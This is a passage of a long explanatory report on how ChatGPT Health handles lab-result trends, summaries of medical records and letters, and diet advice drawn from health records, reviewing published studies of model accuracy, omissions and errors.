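Even a difference well above the threshold may not reflect a change in the patient's health. The reference change value applies only when the two tests are comparable, and tests done over several years by several providers often aren't.

| What differs | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One laboratory measures creatinine with the older Jaffe method, another with an enzymatic one | The Jaffe method also reacts with other substances in the blood, so it can read higher |
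| Unit | D-dimer, a test for blood clots, comes in two kinds of unit | The number roughly doubles or halves |
| Equation | A laboratory adopts a new formula for eGFR | Kidney function seems to jump on a single date |
| Fasting | Triglycerides before breakfast one year and after lunch the next | An apparent rise |
| Preparation | A large meat meal or a creatine supplement before a creatinine test | A rise without any loss of kidney function |

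Some unit errors are easy to spot. Creatinine of 1.0 mg/dL is 88 micromoles per liter, so a chart that mixes the two units would show an implausibly large jump. Unit errors in D-dimer results are harder to spot because the values look plausible in either unit.

The method used to measure creatinine affects the scatter of the results as well as their level. *Routine serum creatinine measurements* compared 26 analyzers. On one of the low-creatinine samples, five exceeded the maximum acceptable scatter of 4.5%, and all five used a version of the Jaffe method. When a patient changes laboratories, their chart can therefore show a false shift, with more scatter before or after it.

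A FHIR lab result has a field for the unit, so software can convert values before plotting them. It can also state the method, though laboratories often leave that out. Records rarely show whether the patient had fasted. If the reference interval printed with each result changed between two tests, the laboratory or its method probably changed too. The safest way to check an apparent jump is to repeat the test at the same laboratory under the same conditions.

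### How models handle repeated measurements

No published study tests how well Health in ChatGPT compares lab results over time. The closest evidence is about whether language models can find the right entries in a FHIR record, which they must do before comparing them.

The largest such test, *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), pairs 2,931 questions based on what clinicians wanted to know with real hospital records that have had the names removed. Typical questions are when a measurement first fell below some value, or how often a patient received a drug. For about a quarter of the questions, the record contains nothing that matches, and the model has to recognize that.

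The records were far too big to give to a model whole. They averaged about 9,000 FHIR resources per patient, or 3 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, and Lee and colleagues limited each model to 32,000. They tried several ways for a model to fetch the data. These are the results for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025:

| How the model worked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
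| Wrote its own FHIR query, one attempt | 25% |
| Used a ready-made search tool, one attempt | 22% |
| Used the search tool once, then wrote code | 33% |
| Used the search tool repeatedly | 20% |
| Used the search tool repeatedly and wrote code | 50% |

Code made the biggest difference. With it, the model can write a short program that sorts results by date, filters them and does the arithmetic, instead of doing all that while reading a long list. On questions about observations, the category that includes lab results and vital signs, o4-mini with a single search answered 2% correctly without code and 20% with code. Three other models, from Google, Alibaba and Meta, scored 44–47% overall with the best setup, so the choice of model mattered less than the tools.

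Many errors came from searching the wrong part of the record or using the wrong code. Asked how many times a patient's ostomy output had been recorded, one model searched the procedures, found nothing and answered zero. There were 68 entries, stored under observations. Another model searched for respiratory rate under the standard international code, but the hospital had used a local one. The same mistake could easily distort a trend chart. If one hospital uses a standard code for creatinine and another uses a local one, a search for the standard code will miss the second hospital's results, and the chart could start late or stop early.

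Even when a model retrieved every relevant entry, it answered less accurately if it also retrieved many irrelevant ones. A model that can read more text at once is therefore only part of the solution.

The 50% is probably well below what ChatGPT can do now. Lee and colleagues tested models that are several generations old, under a tight limit on text, and hospital inpatients have many more measurements than most people who link records from a family doctor. But their questions were easier in that they had definite answers in the record, whereas deciding whether a creatinine trend is real takes judgment as well as retrieval.

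Retrieval also limited the Stanford iPhone app described in *LLMonFHIR*, which answers patients' questions about their own FHIR records. Physicians rated its answers on a scale from 0 to 5. For a question about recent lab values, what they meant and how to improve them, the median accuracy score was 4, but individual scores covered the whole scale, mainly because the app sometimes failed to fetch the relevant results. When it did fetch them, its summaries were generally precise, though it sometimes described a value barely outside the reference interval as far too high. The patients were synthetic, and according to *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), a single patient's records can run to 800,000 lines of raw data.

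Retrieval is easier to check if the model writes a query that ordinary software then runs on the record. The query may still be wrong, but the mistake is visible, and the software returns the same values each time it runs the same query. *FHIRPath-QA* (2026) provides a dataset for this approach, with questions in patients' own words, such as why their heart is racing rather than whether they have tachycardia.

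*MMTClinic* (2026) tested how well models reason over clinical text combined with series of measurements. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72–78% on three reasoning tasks in English, while the much smaller Mistral-7B scored 32% on one and 20% on another. In Bengali, DeepSeek-R1 scored 77–84%. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the scores are better evidence of how much models differ than of what the best current ones can do.

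In the Google experiment with real patient records, the model sometimes confused the timing of events. When a patient asked about a culture taken in November, the model treated an abscess and an antibiotic prescription from August as the immediate reason for it. It answered a question about care after a skin biopsy based on a biopsy from three years earlier, although there had been later visits. Sayres and colleagues also found that the model sometimes treated impossible data as valid, such as wild swings in a patient's height or weight. A typing error of that kind would look like a dramatic trend on a chart. Trend analysis was not among the weakest areas, but it was tested less thoroughly than other skills because the raters considered it irrelevant to many of the questions.

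### Asking about the same data twice

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question about the same data can produce different answers. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists this among the problems of using them in clinical chemistry, and notes that the output can also change with the wording of the prompt and the model's settings. In a product like Health, answers can also vary because ChatGPT may fetch a different selection of results each time.

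Few tests have directly measured how much the answers vary. *LLMonFHIR* reports variability between answers as a limitation of the app. For OpenAI's product with connected data, the only published example is the columnist whose heart health grade moved between F and B in the January version. Nobody seems to have asked ChatGPT many times whether the same set of lab results shows a trend and counted how often the answer changed. The experiment would be cheap, and OpenAI could run it on a large scale.

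Users can check ChatGPT's consistency on a small scale by asking the same question in two new chats and requesting a table of dates, values and units each time. If the tables differ, ChatGPT has missed or misread something. If the tables match but ChatGPT describes the change as worrying in one chat and normal in the other, the data are probably borderline, and the percentage change is a better guide than either answer.

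### Are unprompted alerts worth it?

An update about a newly synced record is useful because results do get overlooked, and a patient who knows that one has arrived can ask the doctor about it. But the news may come at a bad moment. Some patients prefer a short delay, like the Dutch portal users who chose to wait a day, and OpenAI's help page doesn't explain how to delay these updates or turn them off separately.

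Trend alerts are harder to justify when the rule that triggers them is unknown. Suppose ChatGPT compared each result in a panel of 14 tests with the previous one and sent an alert whenever the difference exceeded the 95% threshold. As with flags, about half of all people in stable health would get at least one alert per panel if the tests were independent. Ridzuan and colleagues warn that overreading small changes can lead to unnecessary follow-up tests or changes in treatment.

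Laboratories face the same problem when their software compares a patient's new result with the last one to catch mistakes such as swapped samples. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* uses a 19% limit for creatinine, based on a 99% level instead of 95%, to keep false alarms to 1% or less. For the panel of 14 tests, the 99% level would cut the share of stable people who get an alert from about 51% to 13%.

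A stricter limit also misses more real changes. With the creatinine figures used above, a true rise of 15% would exceed the 95% threshold about half the time, but the 99% threshold only about a quarter of the time. Confirming the first result with a second would also reduce false alarms, though for a yearly blood test that could take another year.

Wearables produce readings every day, which gives a rule many more chances to be wrong. If it raised a false alarm on 1% of days, a user would get three or four a year for each metric, and many watches track ten or more. But daily data also let software average over weeks before comparing, so a well-designed rule could catch real changes with few false alarms. OpenAI may have built one, but without the rule or any figures on false alarms, users can't know how seriously to take an alert. For a lab result, it makes sense to treat a trend alert as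 a reason to look at the original values and perhaps repeat the test, rather than as a finding in itself.

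## How it summarizes a medical history or a doctor's letter

ChatGPT can rewrite a visit note or a specialist's letter in plain language, summarize what has changed since the last appointment, or turn years of records into a timeline. OpenAI has not published test results for any of these tasks with connected records. Outside researchers have often tested plain-language rewriting, mostly with good results. There is less evidence on summaries of long records, and it is less encouraging.

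### What each task requires

Rewriting a single letter is the easiest task because the model has the whole text in its context. It has to expand abbreviations, explain terms and keep every important fact, including how sure the doctor was.

To summarize changes since the last appointment, ChatGPT first has to work out which appointment the user means. Someone who saw a cardiologist in May and a dermatologist in September could get quite different summaries depending on which visit it starts from. The model then has to separate new events from old ones that were only recently recorded. For example, a hospital might not add a 2019 diagnosis to its list until October 2026.

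A timeline is the hardest kind of summary to write. ChatGPT has to find events in what may be hundreds of documents, merge duplicates, and date each event by when it happened. A heart attack in 2014 belongs under 2014 even if the only mention of it is in a note from 2026. It also has to decide what to leave out, which depends on who will read the timeline. A physical therapist needs to know about a knee operation, and an anesthesiologist about a bad reaction to an anesthetic.

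OpenAI's launch post quotes an early user, Blake, who had several overlapping conditions. ChatGPT connected them into "a clear timeline" and wrote summaries for a physical therapist or trainer. This is probably one of the feature's most valuable uses, but also one of the hardest for users to check, because someone who has lost track of their medical history may not notice if an event is missing.

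### One letter in plain language

In this invented example, a lung specialist writes to a patient's family doctor on 14 September 2026:

> Thank you for referring this 58-year-old woman with SOB on exertion. CT chest: no PE. 7 mm nodule RUL, probably postinfectious, malignancy not excluded. Repeat CT 15 March 2027.

A good plain version would be:

> You saw the lung specialist because you get short of breath when you are active. The CT scan showed no blood clot in your lungs. It did show a small spot, 7 millimeters across, in the upper part of your right lung. The specialist thinks it is probably left over from an infection, but can't rule out cancer. You need another CT scan on 15 March 2027, and it's worth checking that someone has booked it. The specialist didn't give a cause for your shortness of breath, so it's worth asking your doctor about that.

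A bad version might be:

> Good news! The CT scan showed no blood clot in your lungs. The specialist found a small spot in your right lung from an old infection and will repeat the scan to keep an eye on it.

The bad version is shorter and friendlier, and it gets two difficult parts right. It treats "PE" as pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), which is the most likely meaning here, though "PE" can also stand for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or physical examination. It also keeps the "no", without which the patient would think she had a clot.

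But the summary presents "probably postinfectious" as a fact and leaves out both the possibility of cancer and the date for the scan. A patient who believes the spot is an old infection and doesn't know when the scan is due may not notice if nobody books it.

A summary that told her only that she might have lung cancer would overstate her risk, since most nodules of this size are harmless. Doctors sometimes mention a diagnosis they consider unlikely just because the patient keeps asking about it. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) give the example of a doctor who writes that cancer recurrence is unlikely, which a model could take as a sign that the doctor is actively considering it.

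### Do plain versions help patients?

Patients understand medical notes better when GPT-4 has put them into plain language. In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes*, Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each participant four hospital discharge notes, two in the original wording and two in GPT-4's plain language, chosen at random. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*, 553 adults completed the study. They answered more multiple-choice questions correctly after reading the plain versions, and people with less health knowledge gained the most.

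The researchers gave more figures in a talk, summarized in Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds March 28, 2025* (2025). Measured understanding rose by 6.1%, self-rated understanding by 18% and confidence by 45%, while reading time fell by half. The gain in measured understanding is uncertain, because 2 Minute Medicine reports it as 1.2 points on a four-question test, which seems much larger than 6.1%. If confidence rises faster than understanding, readers may be less likely to question a mistake. Nearly half of the 1,039 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who left were disproportionately Black or without a bachelor's degree.

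Holderried, Sonanini and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Impact of GPT-4–Generated Discharge Letters on Patients' Medical Comprehension*. They gave each of 48 trained patient actors a German discharge letter and GPT-4's plain version of it, in random order. The actors had to explain in their own words what the patient needed to know to stay safe, such as changes in medication and warning signs. They missed 34.8% of these points with the original letter and 24.3% with the plain one. The improvement was largest for medication.

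However, GPT-4 left 5 of the 72 safety points out of its letters, and Holderried and colleagues excluded those five from the comparison. If those five had counted as missed, readers of the plain letters would have missed about 30% of all points. That would cut the advantage roughly in half, assuming that readers of the original letters missed those five about as often as the others.

Plain-language versions seem to help readers least with follow-up dates. *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (Bert, Rosset and colleagues, 2026) tested invented Italian letters on 341 adults and 791 medical and nursing students. Each person's version depended on whether their age was odd or even, which is weaker than true randomization. In the general group, the median score was 4 out of 5 with GPT-4's version and 2 with the traditional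 one, but readers of GPT-4's version were not significantly better at finding the date of the follow-up appointment. This makes sense because a date needs no rewording, though a plain version can still make it stand out or lose it.

How much ChatGPT's simplification helps also depends on the type of document. In *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification*, readers answered 82% of questions correctly with ChatGPT's versions, compared with 62% with the originals. The gain was large for discharge summaries (62% to 89%) and MRI reports (54% to 80%), but small and not statistically clear for pathology reports (51% to 61%).

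Reading level is a poor substitute for these comprehension tests. The average American adult reads at about an eighth-grade level, and *Readability of AI-Generated Patient Visit Summaries in Orthopedic Surgery* cites a recommendation that patient materials stay at or below sixth grade. Bert and colleagues found that comprehension improved even though the readability score hardly changed. In *Evaluating ChatGPT for converting clinic letters into patient-friendly language*, the new letters were over 40% longer than the originals but had about the same reading level on most scales.

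Asking ChatGPT whether its version is clear probably won't help. *Large Language Models' Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* compared four models' predictions with 99 people's answers and found that all four overestimated how easily people would find information, particularly in longer summaries. Kumar's team preferred the versions GPT-4 wrote when asked to focus on meaning, because these explained concepts and their implications instead of only replacing jargon.

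### What the plain versions leave out or invent

An invented statement in a summary is often believable. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) gives its reviewers the example of a summary that tells patients they switched to oral oxycodone after surgery when the hospital's account doesn't mention a switch. Under the reviewers' instructions, general medical advice doesn't count as an error.

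The best evidence on errors comes from radiology. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) describes the Munich trial, in which 200 cancer patients alternately received a standard CT report or a simplified one. Simplification cut the median reading time from seven minutes to two and the reading level from about grade 14 to grade 9. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies with 12,922 simplified reports, mostly produced by OpenAI models. *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline* tested 100 CT reports of patients with colorectal cancer.

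| Source | Documents checked | Missing information | Wrong or added information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich trial | 100 CT reports | 7% of reports, severe in 4% | Factual errors in 6%, severe in 4%; inappropriate additions in 3% |
| Alabed and colleagues | 7,774 reports for all errors, 4,037 for serious ones | Included in the next column | Any error in 7.2%; clinically significant in 0.9% |
| Colorectal cancer reports | 100 CT reports | Minor findings in 39%, no important ones | 3 inaccurate reports |
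| Holderried and colleagues | 3 discharge letters | 5 of 72 safety points | Not reassessed |
| Clinic letters rewritten by ChatGPT | Clinic letters | None | None |

The 0.9% comes from only two studies, and the Munich trial used a different model, Meta's Llama 3.3, so ChatGPT's true rate of serious errors could be lower or higher than either figure. Newer models are probably better. Clinicians in Alabed's review rated GPT-4's accuracy at 4.77 out of 5 and the older GPT-3.5's at 4.09, and both are several generations behind ChatGPT's current models.

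A single error can be serious. In one of the three inaccurate colorectal reports, the model mistook thickening after surgery for a return of the cancer. In Munich, a radiologist had to review every simplified report before the patient got it. None of the 38 studies in the meta-analysis tested patients who used a model on their own reports.

Clinicians also gave the texts a lower average rating for "no potential for harm" (3.79 out of 5) than for accuracy (4.45). In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, 12 experts rated GPT-4o's simplified versions of 20 heart patients' summaries. They agreed that the text was harmless in 83% of ratings when the model simplified the whole document at once, and in 88% when it worked section by section. Ratings for completeness rose from 78% to 92%, so it may help to give ChatGPT a long letter in parts.

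### Why long records are harder

No published study measures how complete Health's timelines are, but studies of hospital records suggest the likely problems. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. They found that 47% of the summaries left out something clinically relevant and 42% contained an invented statement. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites these figures and adds that the average potential harm was low.

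With newer tools, omissions have become the main problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 invented statements. In the paper's own test, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarized 25 hospital stays, and two doctors reviewed the ten most likely omissions that the OmitEHR software found in each summary. At least one doctor confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary, and both confirmed 2.8. The total could be higher, since the doctors reviewed only ten candidates per summary, but the test included no decoys to show how readily they would call something an omission.

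The doctors agreed on only half of the confirmed omissions because there is no single correct summary. A typical stay in the study had about 580 sentences of notes, and any short summary leaves most of them out. Users can help by telling ChatGPT who the summary is for and what the appointment is about.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. Reviewers who didn't know who wrote each summary rated the AI ones about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but again less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones.

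Language models may do better with more focused histories. AuntMinnie's *Zero-shot LLM pipeline could improve imaging workflows* reports that a system in St. Louis could accurately build structured cancer histories for radiologists, and that GPT-5-mini produced the most complete results. But a cancer history has a fairly fixed set of items to look for, unlike a general timeline.

#### Copied notes

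Clinicians often start a note by copying the previous one. "Awaiting biopsy result" can then stay in the chart for months after the result has arrived, and a drug may be listed in ten notes and recorded as stopped only in the eleventh. A model could easily take the repetition as evidence that the old statement is still true. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), expert reviewers found cases where models treated past conditions as current, an error much like the timing errors in the Google experiment.

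The extra length alone may not make summaries much worse. Liu and colleagues took records from 300 hospital stays and added copied notes until the copies made up as much as half of the text. Models' summaries of the padded records were about as good as their summaries of the originals. But the copies came from the same hospital stay, so the experiment is weak evidence of how models handle statements that have been out of date for years.

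When AI-written summaries made up half of the record, the main model's output was rated 0.43 to 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a scale from 1 to 5, than with the same amount of copied or standard text. There was no such effect when an AI only reworded existing notes, which suggests that the problem is the summaries' content, not their style. This is a reason for ChatGPT users to work from the original documents instead of pasting an old AI summary into a new chat.

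#### Contradictions

If one doctor records asthma and another records chronic bronchitis, the model can't reliably determine which diagnosis is correct. The newer note may be based on more information, or its author may have had less time with the patient. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes projects in which models were good at interpreting individual notes, but researchers still had no solution for conflicting answers from different notes. A model in these projects also couldn't count a patient's metastases across several notes, and irrelevant notes sometimes led to false results. The safest summary gives both diagnoses, with the date and doctor for each.

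#### Too much text

If a record is too long for the model to read at once, software can summarize it in batches instead of searching it, but a detail that seems minor in one batch may matter only alongside something in another. Even when the whole record fits, models tend to use information from the middle of a long text least reliably, according to earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite. Asking about one condition or one year at a time should reduce both problems.

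### From a wrong entry to a confident sentence

A summary can match the record and still be wrong. Suppose a patient gets a rash while taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, and an urgent care doctor writes "possible drug reaction". At the next visit, a nurse adds penicillin to the allergy list, which may have no good way to record the doubt. Two years later, ChatGPT writes "You are allergic to penicillin." This matches the list, but the doctor never diagnosed an allergy. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a model can also make this change itself, turning a possible reaction into an allergy.

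*MEDEC* (2024) cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported a mistake, and 40% of those who did considered it serious. The mistakes most often concerned a current or past diagnosis. AI scribes, which draft notes from recordings of a visit, can add more mistakes. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) reports clinicians' complaints about wrong drug names, wrong diagnoses and invented details.

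Liu and colleagues tested how such errors spread by adding an unsupported diagnosis to each record, worded only as a possibility, and having models summarize the records. The main model repeated the diagnosis in 25% of cases when it was one that often occurs with the patient's illness, and in 16% when it wasn't. It almost always kept the word "possible" or a similar word, and at most 0.6% of summaries presented the diagnosis as confirmed. Models may therefore usually preserve uncertainty stated in a record, and the greater danger could be that a person or program has already removed it. However, a clinician thought that most of the genuine errors that spread would still lead to unnecessary tests or change the patient's care.

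### How to check a summary

OpenAI's help page doesn't mention citations that link each sentence of a summary to an entry in the record. As with lab results, users can ask ChatGPT what it relied on, including the date, author and exact wording behind each statement, and then look for that wording in the original. For a single letter, it is usually enough to check every "no", "not", "possible" and "probable", along with the numbers and dates, against the original.

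This catches the model's mistakes but not mistakes in the record. The patient's memory is often the best check for those, and the user can correct the lists of conditions and medications in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't describe a similar list for allergies, so the patient in the penicillin example would have to explain the mistake in the chat and ask the doctor's office to correct the chart.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the missing information isn't in the summary to check. Researchers are building software to detect them. *OmitEHR* was trained on thousands of clinicians' summaries to identify which facts they usually include, and it can check a new summary in under 20 seconds for $0.13 or less. *CARE* (2026) describes a method that marks likely omissions and unsupported sentences for a clinician to review.

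### Preparing for a short appointment

OpenAI's Ashley Alexander told reporters that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes, Fierce Healthcare reported. A patient who arrives with a one-page history and a few questions could spend more of that time on decisions. Clinicians also have reasons to want better-informed patients. According to RSNA, primary care doctors who work with one of the radiologists behind the lung screening study are getting more calls from patients about their scan reports.

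In *Experiences of Older Mental Health Patients and Their Care Partners*, a small interview study, patients and relatives who read clinical notes without AI said they felt better prepared for appointments and less anxious. Whether AI versions improve the consultation is still unknown. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* describes two planned randomized trials in Germany that should help answer this. One gives neurosurgery patients a plain-language summary before they discuss treatment, and the other gives it to them when they leave the hospital.

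Both trials use a model from Anthropic, and a member of the study team checks each summary before the patient sees it. Good results would be stronger evidence for checked summaries of selected documents than for a timeline that a patient generates alone. A doctor who receives such a timeline still has to compare it with the chart before relying on it, which could offset some of the time saved.

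## What diet advice it gives from a record

OpenAI says that in Health, ChatGPT can consider an allergy or dietary restriction when it suggests recipes or restaurants, and can give general advice on eating that fits the user's test results or goals. The general advice dates from the January version, which offered guidance on diets and workouts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026).

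### When a dinner question needs the record

Since July, ChatGPT can draw on a user's medical record in a chat about dinner, even if the user hasn't mentioned health. Suppose a user with a peanut allergy asks for a Thai menu for four. ChatGPT has to look up the allergy without being told to, then check every ingredient, including those in the satay sauce. If it skips the lookup, the user gets recipes that aren't adapted to the allergy and may assume that they are.

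Typing the allergy into the request is safer because it doesn't depend on ChatGPT finding it in the record. The user's record also won't cover the other three guests. Even when a model has been told about an allergy, it can make mistakes. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* recounts an early test in which ChatGPT put almond milk in a nut-free diet. ChatGPT can read a restaurant's menu but can't tell from it whether the kitchen fries everything in the same oil, so someone with a severe allergy still has to call the restaurant.

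### General advice and medical nutrition therapy

Eating more fiber and less saturated fat is general advice that suits nearly everyone, and someone with high LDL cholesterol can usually follow it without any risk. Medical nutrition therapy, by contrast, is treatment in which a dietitian assesses the patient, sets nutrient amounts to suit the disease, drugs and lab results, and helps the patient keep to them. *Assessment of large language model chatbots for hemodialysis meal planning* (Shi, Hamdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that US rules require dialysis patients to meet with a kidney dietitian at least monthly.

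How much protein a person with kidney disease should eat depends partly on whether they are on dialysis. *Can Personal Requirements Become Supervision for Planning?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) turns clinical guidelines and drug labels into rules that software can check. It limits protein for people with moderate or worse kidney disease to 0.8 grams per kilogram of body weight a day, or 56 grams for a person who weighs 70 kilograms. Shi and colleagues used 1.2 grams per kilogram for most dialysis patients, which is 84 grams for the same person. ChatGPT therefore can't determine from an entry that reads only "kidney disease" whether to recommend more protein or less.

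Even simple diet advice can depend on which drugs a person takes. Many people with high LDL take a statin, and grapefruit can raise the level of some statins in the blood. Leafy greens are fine with the blood thinner warfarin only if the amount stays fairly steady, because their vitamin K counteracts the drug.

### Blood pressure advice for a kidney patient

People with high blood pressure often hear that they should eat more fruit and beans and replace table salt with a potassium-based substitute. This is good advice for most of them, since potassium helps lower blood pressure.

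In this invented example, a 68-year-old man with high blood pressure asks ChatGPT what to eat. He has advanced kidney disease, with an eGFR of 24, and takes spironolactone, a diuretic that makes the kidneys retain potassium. Too much potassium could stop his heart. A banana has about 420 milligrams, a cup of cooked kidney beans about 700, and a quarter teaspoon of salt substitute about 650. Wu and colleagues set a daily limit of 2,000 milligrams for someone with his kidney function, so eating all three would leave him only about 230 for the rest of his food.

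ChatGPT would need these parts of his record to avoid the mistake:

| Record field | This patient | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function (eGFR), with date | 24 | Below 30, the limit is 2,000 mg a day |
| Blood potassium, with date | 5.2 mmol/L | At 5.0 or above, the same limit applies |
| Current medications | Spironolactone | The drug alone sets a limit of 2,400 mg |
| Conditions and treatments | Stage 4 kidney disease, no dialysis | Dialysis changes the protein target and may change the potassium limit |
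| Dietitian's notes | A personal potassium limit, if there is one | It should replace the general figure |

Any one of the first three fields is enough to rule out the salt substitute, so an assistant that checks all three can still avoid the error even if the medication list is out of date. But he asked about blood pressure, so a search of his record could easily miss his potassium and kidney function. ChatGPT would have to identify that its advice would increase his potassium intake, and then look for reasons why that might be dangerous.

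The type of diuretic also matters. Thiazides, another common type, make the body lose potassium. For a man who takes one and has a blood potassium below 3.5, the rules of Wu and colleagues instead set a minimum potassium intake of 3,400 milligrams a day, unless an upper limit also applies.

Better advice would be to eat less salt, season with herbs or lemon, avoid potassium-based salt substitutes, and ask his kidney doctor or dietitian how much fruit and how many beans he can have. Banning these foods entirely would also be a mistake because, as Shi and colleagues point out, fruit and vegetables are otherwise good for the heart.

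### Tests that start from health data

No published study tests the diet advice that Health gives from a connected record. The closest is a study by Wu and colleagues, who used data from a large US health survey, including people's conditions, medications, some lab results and recent food intake, and asked 13 models for seven-day meal plans. An independent dietitian had approved the rules for judging the plans.

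Fewer than 3% of the plans passed when the models simply wrote them. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, with 4 of 150 passing. Adding the rules to the prompt raised its total to 12, but asking for more reasoning didn't help.

The 3% makes the plans look more dangerous than they were, because a plan also failed if it had fewer than 21 different foods in the week or strayed too far from the person's usual diet, and neither is a medical emergency. The share of people whose plan broke a critical rule, such as the potassium limit, ranged from 14% to 33% depending on the model, in a group that the researchers had chosen to cover as many of the rules as possible. Among 4,993 more typical people with at least two chronic conditions, the share was 6.2%, or about one in 16, for GPT-6 Luna, the model family on ChatGPT's free plan since October. The researchers ran the models outside ChatGPT, so the rate in the product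 could differ.

When ordinary software adjusted the portions, checked the whole week and sent the errors back for revision, 136 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 150 plans passed. Letting the model decide when to use the same kind of tools did not work, and the model ran the checker for only nine people. OpenAI hasn't said whether ChatGPT uses software to check meal plans automatically, as in the first approach.

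### Right principles, wrong amounts

Most other researchers typed short case descriptions into chatbots. In *Guideline adherence and expert-rated potential safety concerns in AI-generated dietary advice*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked for advice on cirrhosis, severe scarring of the liver. Shi and colleagues asked for one-day menus for simulated dialysis patients with lab values in their profiles. In *Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility*, Çalık, Demiray and colleagues (2026) used clinical and lab data from six real women with polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder, but left out their medications and allergies. In *An Analysis of the Nutritional Value of Diets*, Dobrowolski (2026) asked for menus for healthy young adults.

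| Source | OpenAI product or model | Output from all models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Liang and colleagues | ChatGPT, exact model unknown | 144 answers | No major errors in ChatGPT's 36 answers, 17 answers with major errors among the other 108 |
| Shi and colleagues | o3-mini | 200 daily menus | ChatGPT's potassium total was within 10% of the reference value in 40% of menus, its phosphorus total in 24% |
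| Çalık and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | 216 daily menus | No model was accurate for all nutrients |
| Dobrowolski | GPT-5.5 | 315 daily menus | Typical menus fell 284–546 calories short of the target |

The cirrhosis test shows that ChatGPT can describe the principles of a medical diet well, but it covered only general advice and a daily protein target, not a full menu with calculated nutrients. Most errors by the other models concerned protein for patients recovering from hepatic encephalopathy, a state of confusion caused by liver failure. Restricting protein in these patients can make them lose muscle they need.

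The amounts are much less reliable, and users can't easily see when they are wrong. In the dialysis test, 96% of ChatGPT's menus listed a potassium total within the patient's limit or no more than 10% over it. But most of those totals were inaccurate, and checking them against the limit would not have revealed the error. All four chatbots tended to underestimate potassium. Çalık and colleagues found the same problem with calories. For all six women, Gemini wrote a plan that listed at least 1,400 calories a day but provided fewer than 1,200.

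Newer models are probably better at arithmetic than OpenAI's o3-mini, but GPT-5.5's 2,000-calorie menus averaged only 1,711 calories this May. Very strict diets also remain difficult. People with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder, need a small, exact amount of the amino acid phenylalanine. In *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, 36 of 48 plans from ChatGPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 provided less than the prescribed amount.

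The models sometimes suggest the wrong foods. *Med-Diet* reports that GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, to patients with an overactive thyroid. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes an earlier study in which ChatGPT's diet plans agreed with guidelines 55.5% to 73.3% of the time, depending on the disease. ChatGPT also gave contradictory advice to patients with several diseases, who have the most to gain from connecting a record.

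*Artificial intelligence diet plans underestimate nutrient intake compared to dietitians in adolescents* cites a more favorable systematic review, in which most studies found ChatGPT's accuracy satisfactory overall, and sometimes as good as a dietitian's or better. The review also warned about safety and about adapting advice to particular diseases.

#### Judging a meal from a photo

A user might also photograph a plate and ask whether it suits their condition. *OmniFood-Bench* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models food photos and a patient's disease, and asked whether the patient should eat the food normally, limit it or avoid it. GPT-5.1 was right about 41% of the time for both kidney disease and diabetes, when guessing would give 33%. It recognized a dish of sweet and sour pork but estimated that it contained about 30 grams of carbohydrates. The dish contained over 80, largely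 because of sugar in the glaze, and the model told a person with diabetes to have a moderate amount.

Errors in carbohydrate counts matter most to people who use the counts to set their insulin dose. In *Comparative accuracy of automated carbohydrate estimation using NutriDish and ChatGPT-5*, 69% of ChatGPT-5's estimates were within 10 grams of a dietitian's figure. Many adults take roughly one unit of insulin for every 10 grams of carbohydrate.

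#### Whether people eat better

Accurate advice helps only if people follow it. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) reports a trial of two language-model features added to a diet chatbot, one to rephrase its messages and one to counsel users. The features had little or no effect on diet, emotional well-being or how much people used the chatbot. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, however, cites an analysis of 19 trials in which various kinds of chatbots led to small to moderate improvements in diet quality. Neither finding shows what effect advice has when it draws on a person's own record.

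### The man who replaced salt with bromide

The best-known case of harm after diet advice from ChatGPT predates ChatGPT Health. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to leave, and the hospital held him involuntarily.

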